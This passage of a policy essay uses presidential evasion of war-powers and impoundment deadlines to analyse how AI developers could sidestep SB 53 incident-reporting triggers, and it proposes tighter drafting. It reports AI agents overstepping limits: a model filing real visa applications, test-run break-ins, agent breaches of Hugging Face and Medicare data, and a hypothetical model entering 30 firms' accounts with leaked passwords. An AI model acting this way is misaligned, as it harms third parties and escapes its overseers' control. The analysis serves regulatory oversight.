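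The literal defence also weakened after May 4, when the Navy began an operation to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. During the operation, it shot down Iranian drones and missiles and destroyed six speedboats. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire, but that the attacks were below the threshold of major combat. Hegseth called the mission "separate and distinct" from the original campaign, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said American forces would shoot only if fired on first. Executive branch lawyers have previously suggested that forces defending themselves on a lawful mission are not being introduced into hostilities.

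Anderson sees a tension in this position, because if the mission was separate, the administration should have reported on it separately. A 2023 amendment requires a report after any unauthorised attack or hostilities involving American forces, even in self-defence, if the Resolution does not already cover the incident. The administration had not filed one, at least publicly.

The ceasefire collapsed in July, and in a letter dated July 10 Trump told Congress that hostilities had resumed on July 7. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* reports that his administration saw the letter as opening a new 60-day window. In April Hegseth had told senators that the clock "pauses or stops in a ceasefire", but a clock that had only paused would resume with the earlier days still counted.

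| Effect of the ceasefire | Days left when fighting resumed on July 7 | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | May 1 |
| It paused the clock after 36 days | 24 | July 31 |
| It ended the first clock | 60, starting when a new report was due | September 7 |

Under the last interpretation, the 60-day limit covered the first 191 days of the war. The conflict continued even after that. On September 15 the House voted 220–204 for withdrawal, its third attempt to limit the war, according to Mediafax's *Deputații americani votează pentru retragerea trupelor SUA din confruntările cu Iranul*.

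### The executive's constitutional case

Trump has also disputed the law's validity, telling reporters on May 1, "I don't think it's constitutional", according to Semafor's *Trump seeks to deflate Iran authorization push* (2026). His letter that day still promised to keep Congress informed "consistent with the War Powers Resolution".

The objection to the limit is a serious one. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war but makes the president commander in chief, and it is widely accepted that he may repel an attack without asking Congress first. Nixon objected that the limit would end this authority automatically, without a vote in Congress. A lawful operation could become unlawful because legislators failed to agree on a text. An enemy that knows the deadline can also try to hold out until it passes. A narrower argument is that no statute can limit the president's power to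 defend the country against a grave enough threat.

But the executive's lawyers have mostly accepted the limit. OLC concluded in 1980 that Congress could generally impose a 60-day limit, and in 1993 that the limit would be constitutional in most circumstances. During the Libya operation, the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that the administration was not challenging the Resolution. Trump's letter of May 1 didn't challenge it either. A narrow reading of "hostilities" lets a president continue an operation without openly claiming that Congress cannot stop him, a claim he might lose in court.

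### Why the courts have not settled the word

The war in Kosovo gave the courts a good opportunity. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on March 24, 1999, President Clinton reported the operation two days later, and the campaign lasted 79 days. Congress rejected a declaration of war by 427 votes to 2 and tied 213–213 on authorising the air strikes, so that measure failed. But it also refused to order an immediate end to the campaign and voted to fund it.

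Representative Tom Campbell and other members of Congress sued. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington held that they had no standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of personal injury that lets someone bring a case. The court reasoned that Congress had ample power to stop the war by legislation, and that members who had failed to persuade their colleagues could not ask judges to stop it instead. The court therefore did not have to decide what "hostilities" means. In separate opinions, Judge Laurence Silberman thought the word too imprecise and too political for any court to apply, while Judge David Tatel thought courts could apply it if a plaintiff with standing sued.

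Silberman's objection has since weakened. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that courts must decide whether a president's actions violate a statute, even in foreign affairs. Anderson thinks service members sent to the conflict have the clearest claim to standing, but the military can reassign them, and they may fear that suing would hurt their careers. States might also have a claim if their universities have to refund tuition to students who are called up.

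In June 2026 both chambers passed a resolution directing Trump to withdraw from the war, the first time they had agreed on such a measure under the War Powers Resolution. But it was a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, most lawyers have thought such resolutions cannot bind the president. A joint resolution could, but the president can veto it, as Trump did with two war powers measures in his first term. Congress can authorise a war by simple majority but usually needs two-thirds of each chamber to stop one.

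In July Representative Gregory Meeks introduced a resolution to make the House sue, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'* (2026). A chamber suing as an institution would have a better claim to standing than Campbell did, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. But the Senate blocked further withdrawal resolutions in September and November, and the government could cite those votes as evidence that Congress is divided.

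The limit has still had some effect. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, changed her vote in April explicitly because the war was about to pass 60 days without authorisation. Anderson also argues that presidents adjust the scale and pace of operations to appear to comply. He expected Congress's control of spending to strengthen the limit, but there is little evidence for this so far. Mediafax reports that Republicans sought up to $73 billion for the war, but that the package stalled in the Senate because of election rules it also contained.

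### A limit defeated by the calendar

A time limit can fail even when its wording is clear. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who does not want to spend money that Congress has approved can ask Congress to cancel the funding, which is called a rescission. He can withhold the money for 45 days while Congress considers the request, but he must release it if Congress does not agree in that time.

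On August 28, 2025, Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4 billion of foreign aid that was due to expire on September 30. The 45 days would run until at least October 12, after the money expired. This tactic is called a pocket rescission. If he had sent the request by August 16, the 45 days could have ended before the money expired.

The administration's best textual argument is that the Act sets no deadline for a request. But on that reading, a president could cancel any expiring funds without a vote by waiting until the last few weeks of the fiscal year to send the request. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Loses Latest Legal Round Over Billions in Foreign Aid* describes the request as timed to let Trump avoid spending the money if Congress did nothing.

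Aid groups were already in court over earlier cuts. On August 13 an appeals court ruled against them and left suits under the Act to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025) reports that Republicans were advancing a bill that would stop the GAO from bringing such suits too. On August 28 an order in the D.C. Circuit's *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025) amended the court's opinion, deleting a statement that the Act also ruled out claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. Judge Amir Ali relied on that law when he ruled for the groups on September 3.

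Public Citizen's *Information for Hill re AVAC v State* (2025) reports that Chief Justice John Roberts suspended Ali's order on September 9, six days after it was issued, and that the full Supreme Court did so on September 26. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court allows Trump to withhold $4B in foreign aid* quotes the Court as cautioning that it was acting "at this early stage". The majority thought the government had made a sufficient showing that the Impoundment Control Act barred the groups' claims.

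The order did not settle whether pocket rescissions are lawful. According to the terms reproduced in Legal Insurrection's *Supreme Court Temporarily Restores Trump's "Pocket Rescission"* (2025), it would last until the courts had resolved the appeal and any petition to the Supreme Court. But the money was due to expire four days later, so The Washington Times (2025) judged the order effectively a victory for Trump.

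An AI rule could fail in the same way if a review takes longer than the model stays in use. Suppose a developer could dispute a model's classification for 90 days, during which its duties for that model were suspended, and it replaced its models every 60 days. It would retire each model before those duties began.

### A developer in the president's position

| | War Powers Resolution | Impoundment Control Act | SB 53 incident reports |
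|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The president | The president | The developer |
| Who can sue | Unsettled; individual legislators generally cannot | The GAO; the 2025 order casts doubt on suits by others | California's Attorney General, for penalties against large developers |
| What happens if nobody acts | Forces should leave, but operations have continued | The president should release the money, but it may expire first | The state receives no report, and the developer's reading stands |

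A developer can use several of the same techniques. It can read "catastrophic risk" as narrowly as the State Department read "hostilities". It can treat 40 break-ins by one model as 40 small incidents, though it might tell its insurer that they were a single event so that it pays only one deductible. It can give a state agency information "voluntarily", without conceding that the law required it, as presidents do when they report "consistent with" the Resolution. It can also overrule its advisers on whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, as Obama overruled his.

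One narrow reading can also be cited to justify the next. The Obama administration cited earlier executive practice when it exempted the Libya operation, and the Trump administration later made a similar argument about its boat strikes. SB 53 is new, but another developer's lawyers could already cite the state's early view that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable.

In other respects a developer is much easier to regulate than a president. It is not commander in chief, and it can lobby against an amendment to SB 53 but cannot veto one. California's Attorney General can enforce a state penalty without facing Campbell's standing problem, and judges regularly interpret words such as "material" and "foreseeable" in disputes about companies. If the state brought a case over an unreported incident, a court would probably have to decide what the definition means. The War Powers Resolution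 contains no fine, whereas SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million, although that is small for a leading developer.

Secrecy makes the problem worse for AI. A naval blockade is public, so senators and lawyers could compare Trump's letter with events within days. When a developer decides that an incident does not qualify, outsiders may never learn that the incident happened. An independent reviewer could correct a wrong interpretation only with access to the facts. Presidents also usually have to defend their interpretations in letters to Congress or before its committees. SB 53 requires a developer to explain its decision only when it concludes that an incident qualifies, so a decision not to report may leave no record outside the company.

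## Drafting triggers that are harder to avoid

If a developer wrongly decides that a trigger does not apply to it, the state may never find out. Lawmakers can draft triggers that make this mistake less likely, and they can give somebody else enough access to catch it. Merger control, banking, aviation and drug regulation have used such remedies for decades, so there is some evidence about how well they work and what they cost.

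### Looking past the form of an arrangement

American merger rules contain an anti-avoidance provision, 16 CFR 801.90. If companies use a transaction or other device to avoid notification, the agencies disregard it and apply the law to the substance of the deal. Under a similar rule for AI, regulators could treat a training run split between two companies as a single run, and paying customers as customers even if their contract calls them "testers".

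The provision works better against companies that disguise a deal than against those that keep it small enough to avoid reporting. Beazer paid a penalty for its partnership, but deals still cluster just below the merger threshold decades after the rule took effect. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations really has stayed below a 10^26 threshold, so a similar provision would not catch it.

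The main drawback is that the government has to prove purpose, usually from internal messages, and companies learn not to put their reasons in writing. A law could shift part of that burden by presuming avoidance when a developer planned a run above 10^26 operations but stopped it less than 5 per cent short of that threshold. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it ran out of money or data. Few companies train at this scale, so few innocent ones would have to explain themselves.

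### Alternative triggers and aggregation

When a law's duties depend on conditions joined by "and", a developer can avoid those duties by not meeting one of the conditions. SB 53 imposes its heavier duties on developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, instead proposes covering developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which SB 53's revenue test misses, but a developer could still avoid coverage by staying below either threshold.

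A law covers many more dangerous models if its conditions are joined with "or" instead of "and". Suppose three tests each catch 70 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly catch 5 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. A law that applies only if a model meets all three would cover 34 per cent of the dangerous models and almost none of the harmless ones. A law that applies if a model meets any one of them would cover 97 per cent of the dangerous models, but also 14 per cent of the harmless ones. The errors of real tests overlap, so the gap would be smaller. Chip export controls give some evidence for this, because Nvidia had to give up far more performance to avoid the licence requirement once it no longer applied only to chips that exceeded two limits.

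One alternative could be to base triggers on the company rather than the model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, as American law often does in insurance and finance, where risky products also change quickly. It doubts that a regulator could keep criteria based on a model's features up to date.

Aggregation rules make it harder to avoid a threshold by splitting an activity into smaller parts. American banks must add together the cash deposits they know a customer made on the same day, so two deposits of $6,000 require a report. The rule did little about people like Ratzlaf, who went from bank to bank, because no single bank saw the whole sum. Aggregation should work better for AI, since a developer can see all of its own training runs and incidents.

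SB 53 already adds up training compute and the revenue of affiliates, but not incidents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that draft European guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems has a similar gap because it assumes that one system causes one failure. The paper's counterexample is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. Deciding which events to combine is difficult. A rule that combined everything one model did would count a popular product's unrelated faults as one enormous incident.

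### Designation by a regulator

A regulator with the power to designate individual models or companies can cover those that every numerical test misses. The EU has this power over models, but has had little time to use it. The United States tried something similar after the 2008 financial crisis, when Congress let a council of regulators place individual insurers and finance companies under stricter supervision.

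General Electric's finance arm responded by selling most of its business, and the council released it in 2016. This avoidance was useful because it made the company less dangerous. MetLife, an insurer, sued instead. A federal judge cancelled its designation in 2016, partly because the council had not considered the cost to the company. By the end of 2018 the council had released the last company of this kind.

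Designation therefore depends on officials who are willing to use it and can defend their reasons in court. The MetLife case took more than a year, which is longer than many AI models stay at the frontier, so a designation that did not apply during an appeal would often come too late.

### A clock based on what the developer should have known

Under American health privacy rules, a hospital has at most 60 days to tell patients about a data breach. That period starts when the hospital learns of the breach or would have learned of it "by exercising reasonable diligence". The hospital is generally treated as knowing what its employees know, so it can't delay the deadline by being slow to tell its lawyers.

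There is less evidence about how well this wording works. In 2017 Presence Health, a hospital network in Illinois, paid $475,000 to settle a case about late notice. The notice was late even counting from the date Presence gave for its discovery, so the case did not test whether it should have known earlier.

For the Australian Medicare breach, such a clock might have started well before August 2026, when OpenAI says it learned what its agent had done in June. OpenAI would have argued that nobody could reasonably have searched so many runs any sooner, and a regulator would need the monitoring logs to settle the question. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, therefore recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve.

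The drawback is uncertainty, because almost any warning looks obvious afterwards. Lawmakers could reduce it by treating developers as knowing about an automated alert after a week, whether or not anyone has opened it. That rule alone would encourage developers to switch alerts off, so lawmakers would also need to set a minimum standard of monitoring. OpenAI has already asked California to require monitoring during training and evaluation.

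### Reporting near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have sent reports to NASA through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes their names and warns the industry about hazards. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though crimes and accidents do not qualify. The system has collected around two million reports, which is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when they have some protection. It is harder to say how many crashes the system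 has prevented, because flying has also become safer for other reasons.

AI developers have near misses too. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic had asked to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none. The incident did no apparent harm, but other developers could learn from it that a model may look for the real system when a simulated one breaks.

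SB 53 would almost certainly not require a developer to report this. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents to include events that "could have caused harm". GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, and would pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. The White House told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately, but the practices that three federal agencies published within days are voluntary.

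Aviation is an imperfect model for frontier AI. Reports are harder to keep anonymous when they could have come from only a few companies rather than from hundreds of thousands of pilots. A safe harbour could also excuse carelessness unless, as in aviation, it excludes serious cases.

The reports would be hard to interpret as well. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a doubling of reported harms could mean worse systems, better detection or more use. Each report should therefore include the number of runs the developer searched. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 test runs amount to about 4 per 100,000. A developer that found 20 in ten million runs would have reported more break-ins but a far lower rate, although its tests might have been easier.

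### Consequences that follow by default

Until 1962, a company could start selling a new drug in the United States 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. When an application for thalidomide arrived in 1960, its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety data were inadequate. She kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. She was still asking when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress then reversed the default, so no new drug could be sold until the agency approved it.

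The old default depended on one stubborn official. The new one protects the public when officials are slow or overworked, but it also delays useful drugs, and economists have argued about the harm from these delays ever since. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes mandatory vetting to decide whether frontier models are safe to release. If no model could be released until its review ended, a shortage of reviewers would pause releases even if nobody had decided to pause them.

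A default is much less burdensome when it leads only to a report. A law could treat any suspected incident as reportable unless the developer explains in writing, within 15 days, why it does not qualify. A developer that gave no explanation would then have to report the incident, and every decision not to report would leave a record. The War Powers Resolution shows the limit of this remedy, because its default has had little effect when nobody could enforce it.

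### Thresholds that change on a schedule

The merger threshold rises with the national economy every year without a vote, but AI rules have no equivalent. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act allows updates to its compute threshold but contains no formula for them. Lawfare describes California's annual review as a way to keep the law current with the technology, but the legislature can ignore the result.

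Leaving the definitions to an agency can also be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which still lacked a settled definition four years later.

The process used to close military bases could serve as a compromise. Congress had struggled to close bases because members protected the ones in their own districts. From 1988, an independent commission drew up a list that took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list, and five rounds closed more than 350 installations. California could let its Department of Technology's definitions take effect in the same way, and extend the review to critical safety incidents. Legislators would lose some control, and companies would lobby the department instead. A formula avoids that but repeats any error in the original number, and for compute, people also disagree about whether the threshold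 should rise or fall.

### Who checks the developer's answer?

Better wording does little if nobody checks whether a trigger has been met. SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits, but only from 2028.

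An auditor can misreport in its client's favor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found that these auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment, they assigned auditors to factories at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

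This supports ARI's proposal that the government should eventually assign a verifier for each area of risk, and be able to order an extra examination when it has cause. Brundage and colleagues would keep auditors private but limit their financial ties to developers and create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. California's AB 1405, as Bauer-Kahan introduced it in 2025, would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report their misconduct. A register helps expose bad auditors, but developers could still choose which registered auditor to hire.

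Audits also have technical limits. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the upper two not yet feasible. Only the highest would rule out significant deception by the company. An audit in 2028 may therefore miss deliberate concealment, but it could still make simpler, useful checks, such as reviewing a developer's reasons for not reporting a sample of incidents. Annual audits would also leave long gaps, so Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change.

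Embedded evaluators can fill those gaps, as METR did during its eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) compares the idea to the peer review that American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, in which experts from each company inspect the others' plants through a separate institute. The article credits this system with making the industry safer, though its author sits on the institute's advisory board. It also warns that such schemes rely on companies fearing stricter rules if they fail, and that the US government may no longer be able to make that threat credibly.

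Evaluators who work by invitation also accept the company's terms. According to Mission Local, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach, they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had investigated the breach. Those were the questions a regulator would most want answered. A law could set what evaluators examine and let them report directly to the state.

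Whistleblowers can report a danger without being asked. SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain employees and lets them sue, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The act covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer with other duties who reads an alarming transcript, may not be covered. The protection also depends partly on the definition of catastrophic risk, so a narrow reading of that definition can keep the person best placed to challenge it from speaking up. Other employment laws may still help, especially if the employee reasonably believes that the company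 broke the law.

The size of a penalty matters most when detection is unlikely. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a developer thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of getting caught, the expected fine for hiding an incident would be at most $100,000, probably less than the bad publicity from reporting it would cost. Merger law sets fines by the day, and at the current maximum of $53,088 a day, a year of concealment could cost about $19.4 million.

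### The first year of SB 53 reports

Neither California nor the companies appear to have published a count of the incident reports filed in 2026. The public knows mainly about incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach, that did not require a report according to the state or the press. The best-known compliance dispute was about OpenAI's own safety framework, not an incident report. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covered that dispute in February.

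Starting in January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of incidents, anonymised and combined. A count of zero would be hard to interpret. Bauer-Kahan said in August that none of the frontier companies had met the act's reporting thresholds when it passed, so a low count might mean that the thresholds cover only incidents worse than those that have occurred.

California's act requires a way for members of the public, as well as developers, to report critical safety incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this citizen reporting. Hugging Face could in principle have used it, although a victim often cannot tell whose model attacked it. The European record is also incomplete. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI told the EU about the Hugging Face breach but not about a May incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages. The institute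 partly blames the uncertain scope of the reporting duty.

Two studies from autumn 2026 assess this approach as a whole. *Regulating the Frontier*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules, and supports it because it holds developers to their safety commitments. The Carnegie study by Ziosi and colleagues also defends SB 53 as a first step, but recommends that government verify what companies disclose. It also recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate AI, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

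The two differ more in emphasis than in principle, but the emphasis affects how one judges the first year. The law's silence about the Hugging Face breach is a tolerable gap if its purpose is to hold developers to their promises, but a failure if its purpose is to produce evidence about risk. Several people who worked on the Carnegie study have since joined organisations with a stake in how the law is judged, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

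### One clause, written twice

The following clause is a simplified version of SB 53's category for loss of control:

> A developer must report a loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, within 15 days of discovering the incident.

A rewritten version could use alternative triggers, aggregation and a should-have-known clock:

> 1. A developer must notify the state if a model that it is training, testing, using or releasing (a) injures someone, (b) enters another person's system or account without permission, or (c) evades a control meant to confine or monitor it, unless the model was invited to attack that control in a test.
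> 2. Events that arise from the same task or the same fault are one incident. If their combined cost to others exceeds $500,000, the developer must also pay for an independent investigation.
> 3. The notice is due five days after the developer knew these facts or would have known them with reasonable diligence. An automated alert counts as known seven days after it is issued.

Suppose that on March 1 an unreleased model, working on a training task, uses leaked passwords to enter accounts at 30 companies and runs its calculations there. Nobody is injured, and each company spends $20,000 on repairs. Monitoring software raises an alert on March 2, an engineer opens it on April 20, and the developer's lawyers finish their analysis on May 11.

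| | Narrow clause | Rewritten clause |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer report? | No, because nobody was hurt | Yes, under 1(b) |
| How many reports? | None | One, covering all 30 companies |
| Is there an investigation? | No | Yes, because the combined cost is $600,000 |
| When is the report due? | Never | March 14 |

Even if someone had been hurt, the narrow clause would have let the developer wait until May 5, or until May 26 if "discovery" meant finishing the legal analysis. Aggregation also means the developer files one notice here instead of 30.

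The rewritten clause has its own weak points. The developer could argue that a password someone had posted online amounted to permission, or dispute the repair costs to get below $500,000. It could also claim that 30 different passwords were 30 different faults, but the words "same task" would defeat that argument. The clause would also catch some trivial cases, such as a model that logs into a customer's abandoned test account. Requiring a short notice in these cases is tolerable, but requiring a shutdown would not be.

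### Objections to broad drafting

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for narrow drafting, praising SB 53 for leaving room to experiment and building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". But a break-in at 30 companies is a demonstrated risk, and so are most near misses. A state that receives reports only of deaths will have very little evidence for building those rules.

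Over-reporting is still a danger, because an agency that receives thousands of notices may overlook an important one. Combined reports help, and so does a short form with a longer follow-up on request. Arnold and Llerena add that some events become less useful to report once people understand them, so an agency should be able to remove categories as well as add them.

Broad words also leave companies unsure of their duties. In merger law, FTC staff help with this by answering questions about whether a deal needs a filing. An AI agency could do the same and publish its answers with the names removed. A developer that disclosed all the facts and followed the advice should not face a penalty if the agency later changed its mind.

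Official discretion is more worrying when an official can stop a model than when they can only ask for a report. For restrictions on models, the Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, judicial review and a congressional override. A reporting duty needs fewer safeguards, but repeated demands for information can amount to harassment, so a court should be able to limit them.

Leaks are the hardest objection to answer completely. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that SB 53 requires agencies to consider trade secrets and public safety when they handle incident reports, which are already exempt from public records requests. But the state may still share the reports with other parts of government, and each copy gives hackers another target. In January 2024, hackers got into a system where the federal cybersecurity agency kept chemical plants' security plans. The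 agency found no evidence that they had taken anything, but records of unfixed flaws in frontier models would attract more capable thieves. The first notice should therefore describe what happened and who was affected, and the developer should keep the technical method until officials need it and can protect it.
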